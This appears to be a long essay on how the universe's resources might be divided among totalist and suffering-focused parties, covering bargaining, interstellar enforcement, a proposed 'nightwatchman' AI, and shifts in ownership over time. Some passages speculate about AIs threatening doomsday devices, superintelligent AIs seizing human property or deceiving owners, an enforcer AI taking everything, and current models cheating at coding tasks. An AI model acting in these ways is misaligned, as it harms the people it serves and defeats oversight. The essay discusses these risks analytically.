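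The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which AI A demands half of the control over a successor's values, while AI B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. Each AI could add a clause under which they compete for control without the device if bargaining fails and the other side has a similar clause. Their demands would stay the same, but failure would be less bad for both. A threatener and a suffering-focused party could use the same kind of clause so that failed bargaining leaves a galaxy empty instead of full of suffering, even if they disagree about what division is fair.

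Even though such agreements make everybody better off, a party might refuse to join because the other side may demand more if failure would do less harm. For example, B might demand 60 per cent if it expects the clause to protect it, but only 50 if it knows that A would never agree to one. The parties could also want different clauses, which would create a new bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when each party would choose such an agreement for itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the paper's positive result depends on assumptions about what the parties believe and on each party being able to verify how the other would have behaved in other circumstances.

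Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider promises that others can check afterwards, a weaker form of commitment. They show that in some settings it is computationally hard even to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study a principal who chooses which game other agents will play but cannot predict the result. Whoever writes the rules for dividing the universe would be in a similar position.

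The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early mistakes could prevent this. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The order of decisions may matter too. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before settling its other bargaining policies will take threats against that goal seriously when it chooses those policies. If it chooses its policies first, it may make riskier demands because it expects the surrogate goal to bear the consequences. Other parties would then have less reason to cooperate.

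## Checking and enforcing the agreement across great distances

A limit on suffering, a ban on threats or a trade of galaxies is useful only if the parties can hold each other to it. Enforcement has to protect each holder's share, make holders observe the limits on suffering they accepted, and ensure that anyone who promises a service in another galaxy delivers it. Courts and police on Earth mostly act after someone breaks a rule, but news of a violation in another galaxy could take millions of years to reach anyone who might respond.

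A broken agreement can also be worse than no agreement. The earlier trade, in which the totalist ran all 100 galaxies carefully, cut total suffering from 100 units to 20. If the totalist then went back to the standard design, suffering would rise to 200, and the suffering-focused party would have nothing left to withhold.

### How often galaxies could negotiate

The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, is 110 million light-years across. Tomasik imagines that its galaxies transmit digital copies of their representatives to a congress at the centre. The most distant delegations need 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions need another 55 million years to travel back, so a trillion years allows roughly 10,000 rounds. Galaxies could send new delegations before the old ones returned, but each would bring less fresh information.

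This calculation ignores the expansion of space, as Tomasik acknowledges, so the true number of rounds is probably much lower. According to a reader's comment on the 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, the small group of galaxies around the Milky Way will lose contact with everything outside it in 100 to 150 billion years. That leaves time for at most about 900 to 1,400 rounds. A congress for the Milky Way alone would need only about 100,000 years per round, but even this would be extremely slow for digital minds that think much faster than people.

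Distance is less of a problem for sending signals. Tomasik cites an estimate that a receiver could detect a 22-terawatt radio signal from 720 light-years away. The range grows with the square root of the power, so sending a signal 55 million light-years without relays would take about a three-thousandth of the Sun's power output. Relay stations would reduce the power needed.

### Cheating at a distance

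In an example from Forethought, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. Earl agrees to make some hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running hedonium probably looks much like one running copies of Earl, so Earl may never find out if Andy makes more hedonium instead.

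Even if Earl finds out that Andy cheated, the news arrives more than two million years late. Earl has been making hedonium for Andy all that time, and Andy's other trading partners may find out even later.

The delay matters less the longer the trade would otherwise last. Suppose Earl's hedonium is worth *b* per year to Andy, running the copies uses resources worth *c* per year to him, and the trade has *T* years left. Honest trade is worth (*b* − *c*)*T* to Andy. If he cheats and Earl stops when the news arrives after *D* years, cheating is worth *bD*. When *b* is twice *c*, Andy gains more by cheating only if *T* is less than 2*D*, or about 5 million years. A patient Andy with a billion years of trade ahead would do better to stay honest. Tomasik notes that repeated dealings also led to cooperation in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, where successful programs began by cooperating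 and retaliated when betrayed.

This kind of deterrence works only if Earl eventually detects the cheating and has something he can stop providing. A suffering-focused party that cedes all its galaxies at the start has no later transfers to stop. Punishment also would not undo the suffering that occurred before the news arrived.

Tomasik considers sending representatives of every faction back from the congress to inspect the home galaxies. But whoever controls a galaxy could destroy the inspectors to hide violations. At its next session, the congress might demand proof that nobody had interfered with the inspectors, but it is unclear how the congress could verify that proof.

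### Defence dominance

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if star systems are defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to seize, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, even against stronger rivals. Owners might still trade or give away some of their stars, but the first allocation would strongly influence who held what for as long as civilisation lasted.

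Known physics gives this idea some support. An attacker in Andromeda could fire enormously powerful lasers at the Milky Way, and the beams would arrive without warning. But the attacker would be aiming by light that was 2.5 million years old, and the beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to be hit after that long, but habitats that change course at random would be almost impossible to hit.

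Projectiles can steer towards moving targets, but they give the defender some warning. One travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender only has to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. Invasion ships have to slow down before they arrive, and the exhaust from their engines could make them visible for thousands of years.

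A defender that relies on dodging attacks may have to give up the most efficient structures, such as a shell of solar collectors around a star. The defender's advantage is also smaller between neighbouring stars, where the attacker's information is only years or centuries old. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) thinks that basic physics favours the defender, but it is hard to say by how much. Stone had earlier predicted, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, that attackers would have the advantage in conflicts between star systems.

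If defence does dominate, a suffering-focused party could keep its galaxy empty even if much stronger totalists wanted to fill it. But a holder who filled a galaxy with misery, or threatened to, would be just as safe, because nobody who objected could invade to stop it. And if a suffering-focused party lent its galaxies to a totalist who then broke the agreement, it couldn't take them back.

Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that some settlements will go badly wrong. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, about 20 would. If those 20 alone contained extreme suffering, a totalist might regard it as a tiny fraction of the whole, while a strict suffering-focused party would see an immense disaster.

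Vacuum decay would be a disaster for both sides. In this hypothetical event, a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches, so one reckless holder could ruin many others' shares. Stone suggests in an earlier essay that the most likely motive for deliberately causing such a catastrophe would be to end vast suffering. If so, even holders who don't care about suffering in other galaxies have a reason to support limits on that suffering.

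### The nightwatchman proposal

In August 2026 Forethought proposed putting an enforcer in every settlement, so that nobody would have to send one across space after a violation. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which enforces contracts, protects property, defends its citizens and does nothing else. The proposal works roughly as follows:

1. People agree on the nightwatchman's design and rules before settling other star systems, even if this means a long delay. Every probe that leaves the solar system must then carry a copy of this superintelligent AI.
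2. In the new colony, the nightwatchman keeps enough power that nobody can overthrow it. It may have to monitor industry and the creation of other superintelligent AIs, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it.
3. It lets new probes leave only if they carry a copy of it and obey any rules against wasteful races for territory.
4. It, or a delegate it trusts, audits how the colony uses computers and other resources. It stops anyone who tries to break the universal rules, such as the one against astronomical suffering.
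5. It monitors and enforces contracts between settlements if the parties ask it to.
6. It changes its rules when it receives an update from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote to ban something new or a warning about a newly discovered danger.

Earl and Andy could therefore name the nightwatchmen in their contract, and the one in Andromeda would check whether Andy's computers were running copies of Earl. A suffering-focused party could use a similar contract to hold a totalist to the careful design, which the universal rules might not require.

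The nightwatchman would have to be ready before large-scale settlement begins. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. A slow mission launched in the next few decades would not necessarily ruin the plan, though, because faster ships could probably catch up with it later, as Stone points out in an earlier essay.

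To keep an AI that enforces a constitution or treaty faithful to its rules, Forethought suggests storing copies of it in several places and reloading the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. Each party to a treaty would also need to verify that all the others' military and police AIs obey it, which would require a much better understanding of how AIs work internally.

Updates to the rules can't travel faster than light. If someone on Earth discovered a new way to trigger vacuum decay, the nightwatchman in Andromeda would learn of it 2.5 million years later, by which time someone there might have made the same discovery. A vote across the whole supercluster would take 110 million years.

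Voting could also reopen the dispute about population ethics. A totalist majority could relax the limits on suffering, and a suffering-focused majority could tighten them until nobody was allowed to populate a galaxy densely. A party that gave up resources in return for a limit would therefore want a guarantee that no later vote could change that limit.

### Drawbacks of the nightwatchman

That guarantee would increase the risk of making bad rules permanent, which Forethought lists as one of the main drawbacks. A short code that is easy to change would leave more room for moral progress, but someone could find a loophole in it or rewrite it. Forethought argues that its proposal may be close to the least permanent arrangement that can prevent catastrophe, since the alternatives include filling space with hedonium or letting a very wise AI make every important decision. It would still postpone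 making any version of the rules final until people had reflected carefully.

A flawed nightwatchman could endanger every settlement. Using several different designs would reduce this risk, but it would also make it more likely that at least one has a flaw. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing. With one design everywhere, there is a 1 per cent chance that every galaxy loses its protection. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the galaxies, they will almost certainly not all fail, but the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 per cent.

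The expected number of unprotected galaxies is the same with one design or several. For suffering that stays within a galaxy, using several designs therefore avoids the worst outcome without raising the expected harm. For vacuum decay, a single design is safer, because one unprotected galaxy could be enough to destroy the others.

Surveillance is another drawback. Forethought thinks the nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial facility in a star system, which would conflict with some people's ideas of privacy and freedom. Stone reached similar requirements for a galactic government in an earlier essay and remarked that several of them basically describe God. Limits on suffering could require the most intrusive monitoring, since creating a suffering digital mind may take only a computer rather than the large factory that a superweapon may require.

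Forethought would limit surveillance to what each rule needs. Tax enforcement could miss a few evaders without much harm, but monitoring for vacuum decay would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

The nightwatchmen could limit the surveillance by switching themselves off once people have settled every reachable star system and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could then no longer reach the others. Most lives might be lived after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance.

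But Forethought acknowledges that this would not prevent suffering after the switch-off. If most lives come later, the limits on suffering would protect only a small fraction of them. For example, if 99 per cent of all activity in the 100 galaxies took place after the switch-off and the totalist then returned to the standard design, total suffering would be about 198 units instead of the promised 20. The suffering-focused party would be better off keeping its galaxies empty than accepting a contract that ended at the switch-off.

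### Mixed factions

Tomasik's alternative is to give each galaxy a proportionate mixture of factions, so that each faction has enough local power to keep the others in check. The factions would settle most disputes within their own galaxy, and nobody would have to trust a single all-powerful AI. Any cheating in the Milky Way would have a witness within about 100,000 light-years, instead of millions of light-years away.

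People who want whole regions to themselves could lose a lot from mixing, which roughly halved both parties' scores in the earlier example of near and distant resources. The loss would be much smaller in the trade between the totalist and the suffering-focused party. If the suffering-focused party kept 1 per cent of every galaxy as a base for observers, the totalist's score would fall only from 9,480 to about 9,385.

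Observers with so little territory could probably report cheating but not stop it. Defence dominance would make them harder to destroy, but it would also help the totalist resist them. The suffering-focused party could have a much stronger presence, because it could keep up to about 48 per cent of every galaxy before the totalist would be better off without a deal. Near that limit, though, the totalist would get almost none of the gains from the trade.

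The balance could also collapse. Tomasik worries that factions in some galaxies might go to war and eliminate one another, and doubts that the rest of the supercluster could detect this or send a police force to intervene. Wars within a galaxy would be more tempting than wars between galaxies, because shorter distances reduce the defender's advantage. The nightwatchman would prevent them by staying stronger than all the factions, but that strength would also make it dangerous.

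### Limited audits

Owners could instead accept an audit that reveals only whether they are creating more suffering than the agreement allows. Other parties might then demand less in return for letting them have a galaxy.

An owner who controls the audit could falsify the results, while a single outside auditor could invent a violation as an excuse to seize the galaxy. It might be safer for several parties to appoint auditors, inspect at random and divide control of the sensors, much as inspectors monitor nuclear sites. But auditors could still collude or miss something. The parties might also jointly design an AI auditor to stay neutral and detect attempts to deceive it. Stone quotes a related suggestion by Jacob Watts for a monitor that instantly deletes irrelevant information and can do little except alert others.

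These audits would be much less oppressive than a nightwatchman with the power to control a whole settlement, but someone would have to respond to the alarm. If it came from Andromeda, people in the Milky Way would receive it 2.5 million years later, and defence dominance might prevent them from helping. Audits therefore seem more useful in a galaxy with several strong factions, or as a way to restrict what a nightwatchman can learn. Like the universal rules, any audit would need an agreed definition of suffering.

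Stone also considers limiting each holder's resources to less than it would need to trigger a universe-wide disaster. A stronger central enforcer or an alliance of neighbours would enforce the limit. If the disaster required the energy of many stars, the limit might prevent it without close surveillance. It would do much less to prevent suffering, because a holder could create an enormous amount of suffering with the energy of a single star.

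### Whether human property would survive

All these schemes assume that superintelligent AIs would respect the division. One critic of the idea of owning galaxies calls this a failure of imagination, arguing that property rights depend on someone powerful enough to uphold them. The Aztecs' wealth did not protect them from the militarily stronger Spanish, and a superintelligent AI could just as easily ignore human records of ownership. It might also trick people into signing their property away.

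Several AIs might respect each other's property to avoid conflict, but they would not necessarily respect human property, just as people don't feel bound by the territories that dogs mark. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it gained power.

One reply is that companies may succeed in making AIs that follow a published specification, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. Today's institutions could then survive, partly because nobody would have time to replace them. The critic answers that a document written for chatbots is unlikely to control a superintelligence. Another sceptic notes that current models still cheat at programming tasks, which suggests they haven't fully absorbed their instructions.

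A second reply is that the people who control a superintelligent AI might need a simple way to divide its benefits, and might choose something like property. They could even use existing shareholdings as a guide. But the person who makes this argument thinks there is a more than 90 per cent chance that a superintelligent AI would ignore property rights.

Others point out that territorial rights can arise without courts or governments. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed contests over a prize of value *V* in which the loser of a fight loses *C* through injury. Two equally strong animals that always fight each expect (*V* − *C*)/2, which is negative if *C* is greater than *V*. They do better by following a rule that whoever arrived first keeps the prize. But this reasoning applies to opponents who can hurt each other, so an AI that could evict people while losing almost nothing would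 have little reason to follow such a rule.

The critic's argument is strongest against plans to carry today's wealth into space, such as letting shares in AI companies determine who gets which galaxies. It is weaker against a new division, possibly into equal shares, that AIs have been successfully built to enforce, because that division would not depend on respect for existing property. But if superintelligent AIs don't follow their makers' rules, equal shares are no safer than unequal ones, and a nightwatchman AI might also take everything for itself.

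## Changes in population, values and ownership after the division

Even if enforcement works and nobody can seize a galaxy or break a rule unnoticed, the division still has to keep the support of people who had no part in making it. The parties will gain members, their heirs may want different things, and some owners will sell.

### When one side multiplies

Totalists think it is good to create happy people, while people who oppose creating anyone will have no descendants. A division between the two groups may therefore start out balanced and become lopsided as each side acts on its beliefs.

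In an invented example, a totalist group and a suffering-focused group each have 1,000 members and 50 galaxies, and every member has one vote on the rules they share. The totalists double in number every century, while the suffering-focused members have no children but live for a very long time. After one century the totalists have two-thirds of the votes, which is enough to amend many constitutions. After ten centuries they have 1,024,000 of the 1,025,000 votes, or 99.9 per cent.

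Digital minds could grow in number far faster than humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software is easy to copy exactly, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A group that doubled every day would have 99.9 per cent of the votes in ten days.

The example assumes that totalists have large families, which they may not. American women had more than four children on average until the late nineteenth century. Forethought calculates that if that average had never fallen below four, the United States would now have over a billion people. Families shrank as the country grew richer, even though a totalist might regard the absence of those additional people as an enormous loss.

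Children also don't always agree with their parents. If one in ten totalists switched sides each century, and the converts had no children, the totalists' share of the vote would level off at about 80 per cent. If three in ten switched, it would level off at about 40 per cent. The smaller group is therefore in most danger when newcomers reliably keep their creators' views, which designers of digital minds might be able to ensure.

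### What newcomers can claim

The table shows what the suffering-focused group would have after ten centuries under three rules.

| Rule | Its galaxies | Holding per member, compared with a totalist |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' shares never change | 50 | 1,024 times as much |
| Everyone alive shares a tenth of all galaxies equally at the end of each century | About 21 | About 270 times as much |
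| Everyone alive shares all the galaxies equally | About 0.1 | The same |

Under fixed shares, a side's population growth reduces only its own members' resources, but the totalists' descendants end up far poorer than their neighbours because of a bargain made before they were born. Giving everyone an equal share removes that inequality, but the smaller group then loses almost everything it bargained for. If a tenth is redistributed each century, the smaller group still loses it, only more slowly.

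Fixed shares might not last if everyone has an equal vote. The totalist majority could double its holdings by voting to take 50 empty galaxies, and would sincerely believe that leaving them empty was a terrible waste. A smaller protected share would be less tempting to take. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 0.01 per cent of resources to humans and the rest to digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into well-being. A totalist would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving those minds everything, while ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder task is to stop one side from trampling the other later, but at least in this case the digital minds would gain almost nothing by taking the humans' share.

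Someone with a person-affecting view has no reason to create the newcomers and may have a reason to prevent their creation. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued along these lines against creating beings whose claims would outweigh those of humans. But once the newcomers exist, their welfare matters under the same view. A person-affecting party that wants to keep its share therefore has to object before they are created, or find some other ground for keeping it.

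Public benefits raise the same problem as dividing galaxies. If digital minds multiplied quickly and each could claim a basic income, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. Paying according to need wouldn't help the humans much. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life if it went to the digital minds.

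Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who wants to create a new mind might have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or obtain a permit from a limited quota. Totalists could accept a bond more easily than a quota, since they would want their new people to have enough resources anyway. A quota would limit how many people they could create, which was their reason for wanting galaxies.

### Copying oneself

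Equal shares would also give people a selfish reason to reproduce. Suppose *N* people divide resources *R* equally, and making a copy of oneself takes *k* resources. Someone who makes one copy goes from holding *R*/*N* to sharing 2*R*/(*N* + 1) with the copy, which is nearly double when *N* is large. Copying therefore leaves the pair better off as long as *R*/*N* is more than about *k*. If everybody acts on this, the population grows until each share is worth no more than about *k*, including the shares of people who didn't copy themselves.

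Elections have the same weakness. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observe in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up the rule of one person, one vote. A party that thinks it wrong to create anyone at all could not join a race to create voters, but a strict suffering-focused party could, since creating voters who never suffer does no harm by its standards.

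One remedy would make people share their vote with their copies, so a holder who made 999 copies would belong to a group of 1,000 with one vote between them. But it is hard to say how much editing turns a copy into a new person, or whether two copies that have lived apart for 500 years should still share a vote. Parents could also avoid the rule by designing children who are not copies but have the same opinions. A rule that avoided all these problems would have to divide each founder's vote among all their descendants, which would effectively fix the founders' shares permanently.

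Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies that someone made illegally, to discourage people from making them. The copies themselves would have done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence, but that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment.

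### Minds that never agreed

The founders could try to prevent later challenges by creating minds that approve of the division. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. They compare the humans these minds would protect to other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

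This might keep the peace, but people's approval is weak evidence of fairness when those who benefit designed them to approve. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many more would object if parents altered their children's genes to make them loyal to a property settlement. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives, but they warn that consent won't reliably protect it. If employers prefer unusually compliant workers, one compliant mind could copy itself many times, creating a vast exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their treatment.

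Newcomers who object can organise and vote, but Forethought notes that people who don't exist can't complain about not existing, so only totalists will speak for them.

### Whether heirs would keep the founders' values

A share of resources protects a moral view only as long as the share's owner holds that view. Tomasik, who suggested dividing the universe before anyone launches the first probes, doubts that such a settlement could last. A permanent compromise would require digital agents to preserve their goals for billions of years while they learn and change. Tomasik expects the beliefs and values of agents in isolated galaxies to diverge, perhaps until the agents come into conflict.

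Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, gives several reasons for this doubt. A future civilisation may be a society of many interacting agents, like an economy, with no single set of goals that anyone could write down and protect. Digital minds would also be easier to alter than human brains, whose similar structure has kept some human values fairly stable. And an AI that keeps improving itself could damage its goals with each change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Tomasik quotes, argues that such an AI must prove each change correct, because even a one-in-a-million chance of error per change would almost certainly make it go wrong over a billion changes. Tomasik thinks such proofs would be extremely difficult, especially for the learning systems that now seem the most likely route to advanced AI.

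There are also good reasons to expect goals to last. An agent that loves books doesn't want to become one that burns them, so it will try hard to protect its present aims. Copies and backups would give a digital agent better ways to do this than people have ever had. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could preserve entire minds and support extremely stable institutions with almost any values. A preserved founder could then give later generations an opinion on new proposals. Tomasik questions how useful this advice would be, because a human mind might understand very little about a galaxy full of much faster and better-informed minds.

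Backups can make an AI trustee's aims much more durable. If a trustee has a one-in-a-million chance per century of losing the founder's aims, its chance of keeping them for a billion years is about 0.005 per cent. If there are three trustees, and any two that still agree repair the third at the end of each century, they fail only if two go wrong in the same century. The chance of this happening within a billion years is about 0.003 per cent. But this calculation holds only if the trustees fail independently. The repairs would not correct a mistake in their original instructions or the effect of an argument that persuaded all three.

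Readers of *AI 2040 Plan A*, AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario, disagreed about how long religious settlers would keep their faith. One reader said they would be surprised if a dogmatic community kept the same dogma for more than a few thousand years, and thought it would more likely last a few hundred. Another replied that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that the practice would spread as people competed to show their devotion. The first reader doubted that many would choose this, but suggested forbidding permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

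Value drift is particularly dangerous for a strict suffering-focused party, because its heirs could fill a galaxy with miserable people and nobody could undo that suffering. If a totalist's heirs leave a galaxy empty for a million years, they lose the lives it could have supported in that time, but a later generation can start again. The suffering-focused party needs every generation to keep its values, which gives it a reason to trade its galaxies early for limits on suffering, provided it trusts whoever enforces the limits more than it trusts its own heirs.

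### Luck and patience

Ownership can also shift between views even when nobody changes their mind. Tomasik discusses an argument by Paul Christiano that advanced AI might make the distribution of values more stable. Owners may be able to pass their values on to machines more completely than to children or employees, and a larger share of new wealth will come from investments. Someone who owns 1 per cent of the world could then keep about 1 per cent as it grows. Christiano didn't think this especially likely.

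Tomasik replies that investors earn different returns, since some buy Google and others buy Pets.com, an online shop that failed in 2000. Christiano accepts that the argument shows only that shares stay constant on average. That is good enough for a party with linear preferences, but a party with satiable preferences could lose nearly everything it cares about through bad luck. Losses from wars and revolutions aren't random, because people with similar values tend to live near each other and a coalition may form to bring down whoever is strongest.

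Patience has a more predictable effect. Suppose two holders begin with equal wealth and earn 1 per cent a year, but one spends the income and the other reinvests it. After a century the saver has 73 per cent of their combined wealth, and after a thousand years more than 99.99 per cent. Altruists may save more than others because they care about people in the distant future, and they may have more children. Forethought therefore considers whether altruistic values would eventually become dominant.

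Forethought gives several reasons for doubt. A patient holder may want a very long life of private pleasure, or may be devoted to a mistaken ideology. Discounting the future may be morally right, in which case the savers are wrong. And if people settle the most important questions soon, patience won't have time to make much difference. Bostrom and Shulman add that unregulated competition may favour whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run, which could reward haste rather than patience.

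Saving also does little to settle the dispute between totalists and suffering-focused parties, since either side can be patient. Savers can enlarge their share of the universe only if others are willing to sell, so the effect of patience depends on the rules for resale.

### Free resale and its critics

Free resale lets people exchange galaxies they don't want for things they do. A person with satiable preferences could sell distant galaxies and live extremely well on the proceeds, and the suffering-focused party can trade with the totalist only if it is free to give galaxies away. But repeated sales could undo an equal division. *If stars were given out today* calculates that if the Milky Way's stars were distributed according to present wealth, people with more than a million dollars would average about 400 stars each, while the poorest two-fifths of the population would average 0.16.

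How far resale would move ownership in this direction depends on the price. At $250 per galaxy, the low price considered earlier, all 20 billion galaxies would cost $5 trillion. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, so they could buy every galaxy with less than a third of their wealth. At $25,000 per galaxy, they could afford only about 3 per cent of the galaxies. One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners, even if most of them care little about space.

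In July 2026 a critic compared the scenario's tradable claims to the share vouchers that the Russian government gave ordinary citizens when it privatised state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The critic expects the scenario to turn out better than at least 95 per cent of likely futures, but thinks it is wrong to accept a permanent underclass, even a rich one. A reader of the criticism was more pessimistic, and expected the largest owners to use their wealth to change the laws in their favour.

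The comparison is only partly convincing. Many Russians sold during an economic collapse when they badly needed cash. In the scenario Astral Codex Ten describes, a public dividend reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035, so few people would have to sell a galaxy to pay for food. The owners' ignorance is a closer parallel. Hardly anyone could judge what a galaxy will be worth in a million years, and better-informed buyers could take advantage of that.

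### Unsaleable shares

The critic's first proposal is to ban all transfers of shares. People could not sell their shares, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Existing law already restricts some similar transactions, including the sale of organs and the transfer of most pension rights. *AI 2040*'s supplement calls even its possible waiting period for sales somewhat paternalistic.

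The critic accepts that a ban would prevent some beneficial trades, and the suffering-focused party could lose a great deal as a result. In the earlier example, that party prevented about nine-tenths of all suffering by ceding just 1.7 galaxies. If it can't transfer any galaxies and has nothing else the totalist wants, it can't prevent any of that suffering.

Some agreements could still be possible under the ban. The million owners who each gain by funding happy civilisations don't have to exchange galaxies, because each can use their own for the common purpose. The law would have to let them make binding promises about how they will use their property, but a permanent promise can amount to a sale. A milder rule might protect a minimum holding. If everyone began with the equivalent of two and a half galaxies and had to keep one, they could still trade 60 per cent of the total, and nobody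 could lose everything in one bad trade.

### Later rounds of allocation

The critic would also leave most resources unallocated, so that later generations could correct the mistakes of earlier rounds. *Carving up the future* gives a historical reason for caution. Spain and Portugal agreed on how to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent. *How to make the future better* also recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

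Waiting, however, favours groups whose population views lead them to grow faster. Suppose the two groups of 1,000 divide a tenth of all galaxies equally per head now, another tenth after a century, and the rest after a thousand years. The suffering-focused group gets 5 per cent of all galaxies in the first round, 3.3 per cent in the second and almost nothing in the third. Its total is about 8.4 per cent, compared with 50 if the groups had divided everything at once. A group that expects to be outnumbered should therefore want an early division, while one that expects to grow has good reason to argue for waiting.

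A reader warned the critic that people could exploit later rounds by cloning themselves. The critic replied that the rules could count clones as one person, and that forcing other offspring to share one's values might violate their rights. These answers would deal with the crudest schemes but wouldn't affect totalists who raised large, happy families.

Later rounds also make it harder to strike lasting bargains. In the example, the suffering-focused group would still receive enough galaxies to trade for gentler designs. The totalists would end up with about 91.6 of the 100 galaxies, and about three more would compensate them for using the careful design in all 91.6. But most of the future owners don't exist during the first round, so they can't agree to anything then, and they may not feel bound by what their ancestors signed.

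The founders could reduce both problems by fixing at the start what fraction of every later round each group gets, while leaving the choice of regions and the detailed rules until people know more. Neither side would then gain galaxies by multiplying, and each could promise part of its future share. But the totalists' million descendants would still have to share half the universe while a thousand people kept the other half empty.
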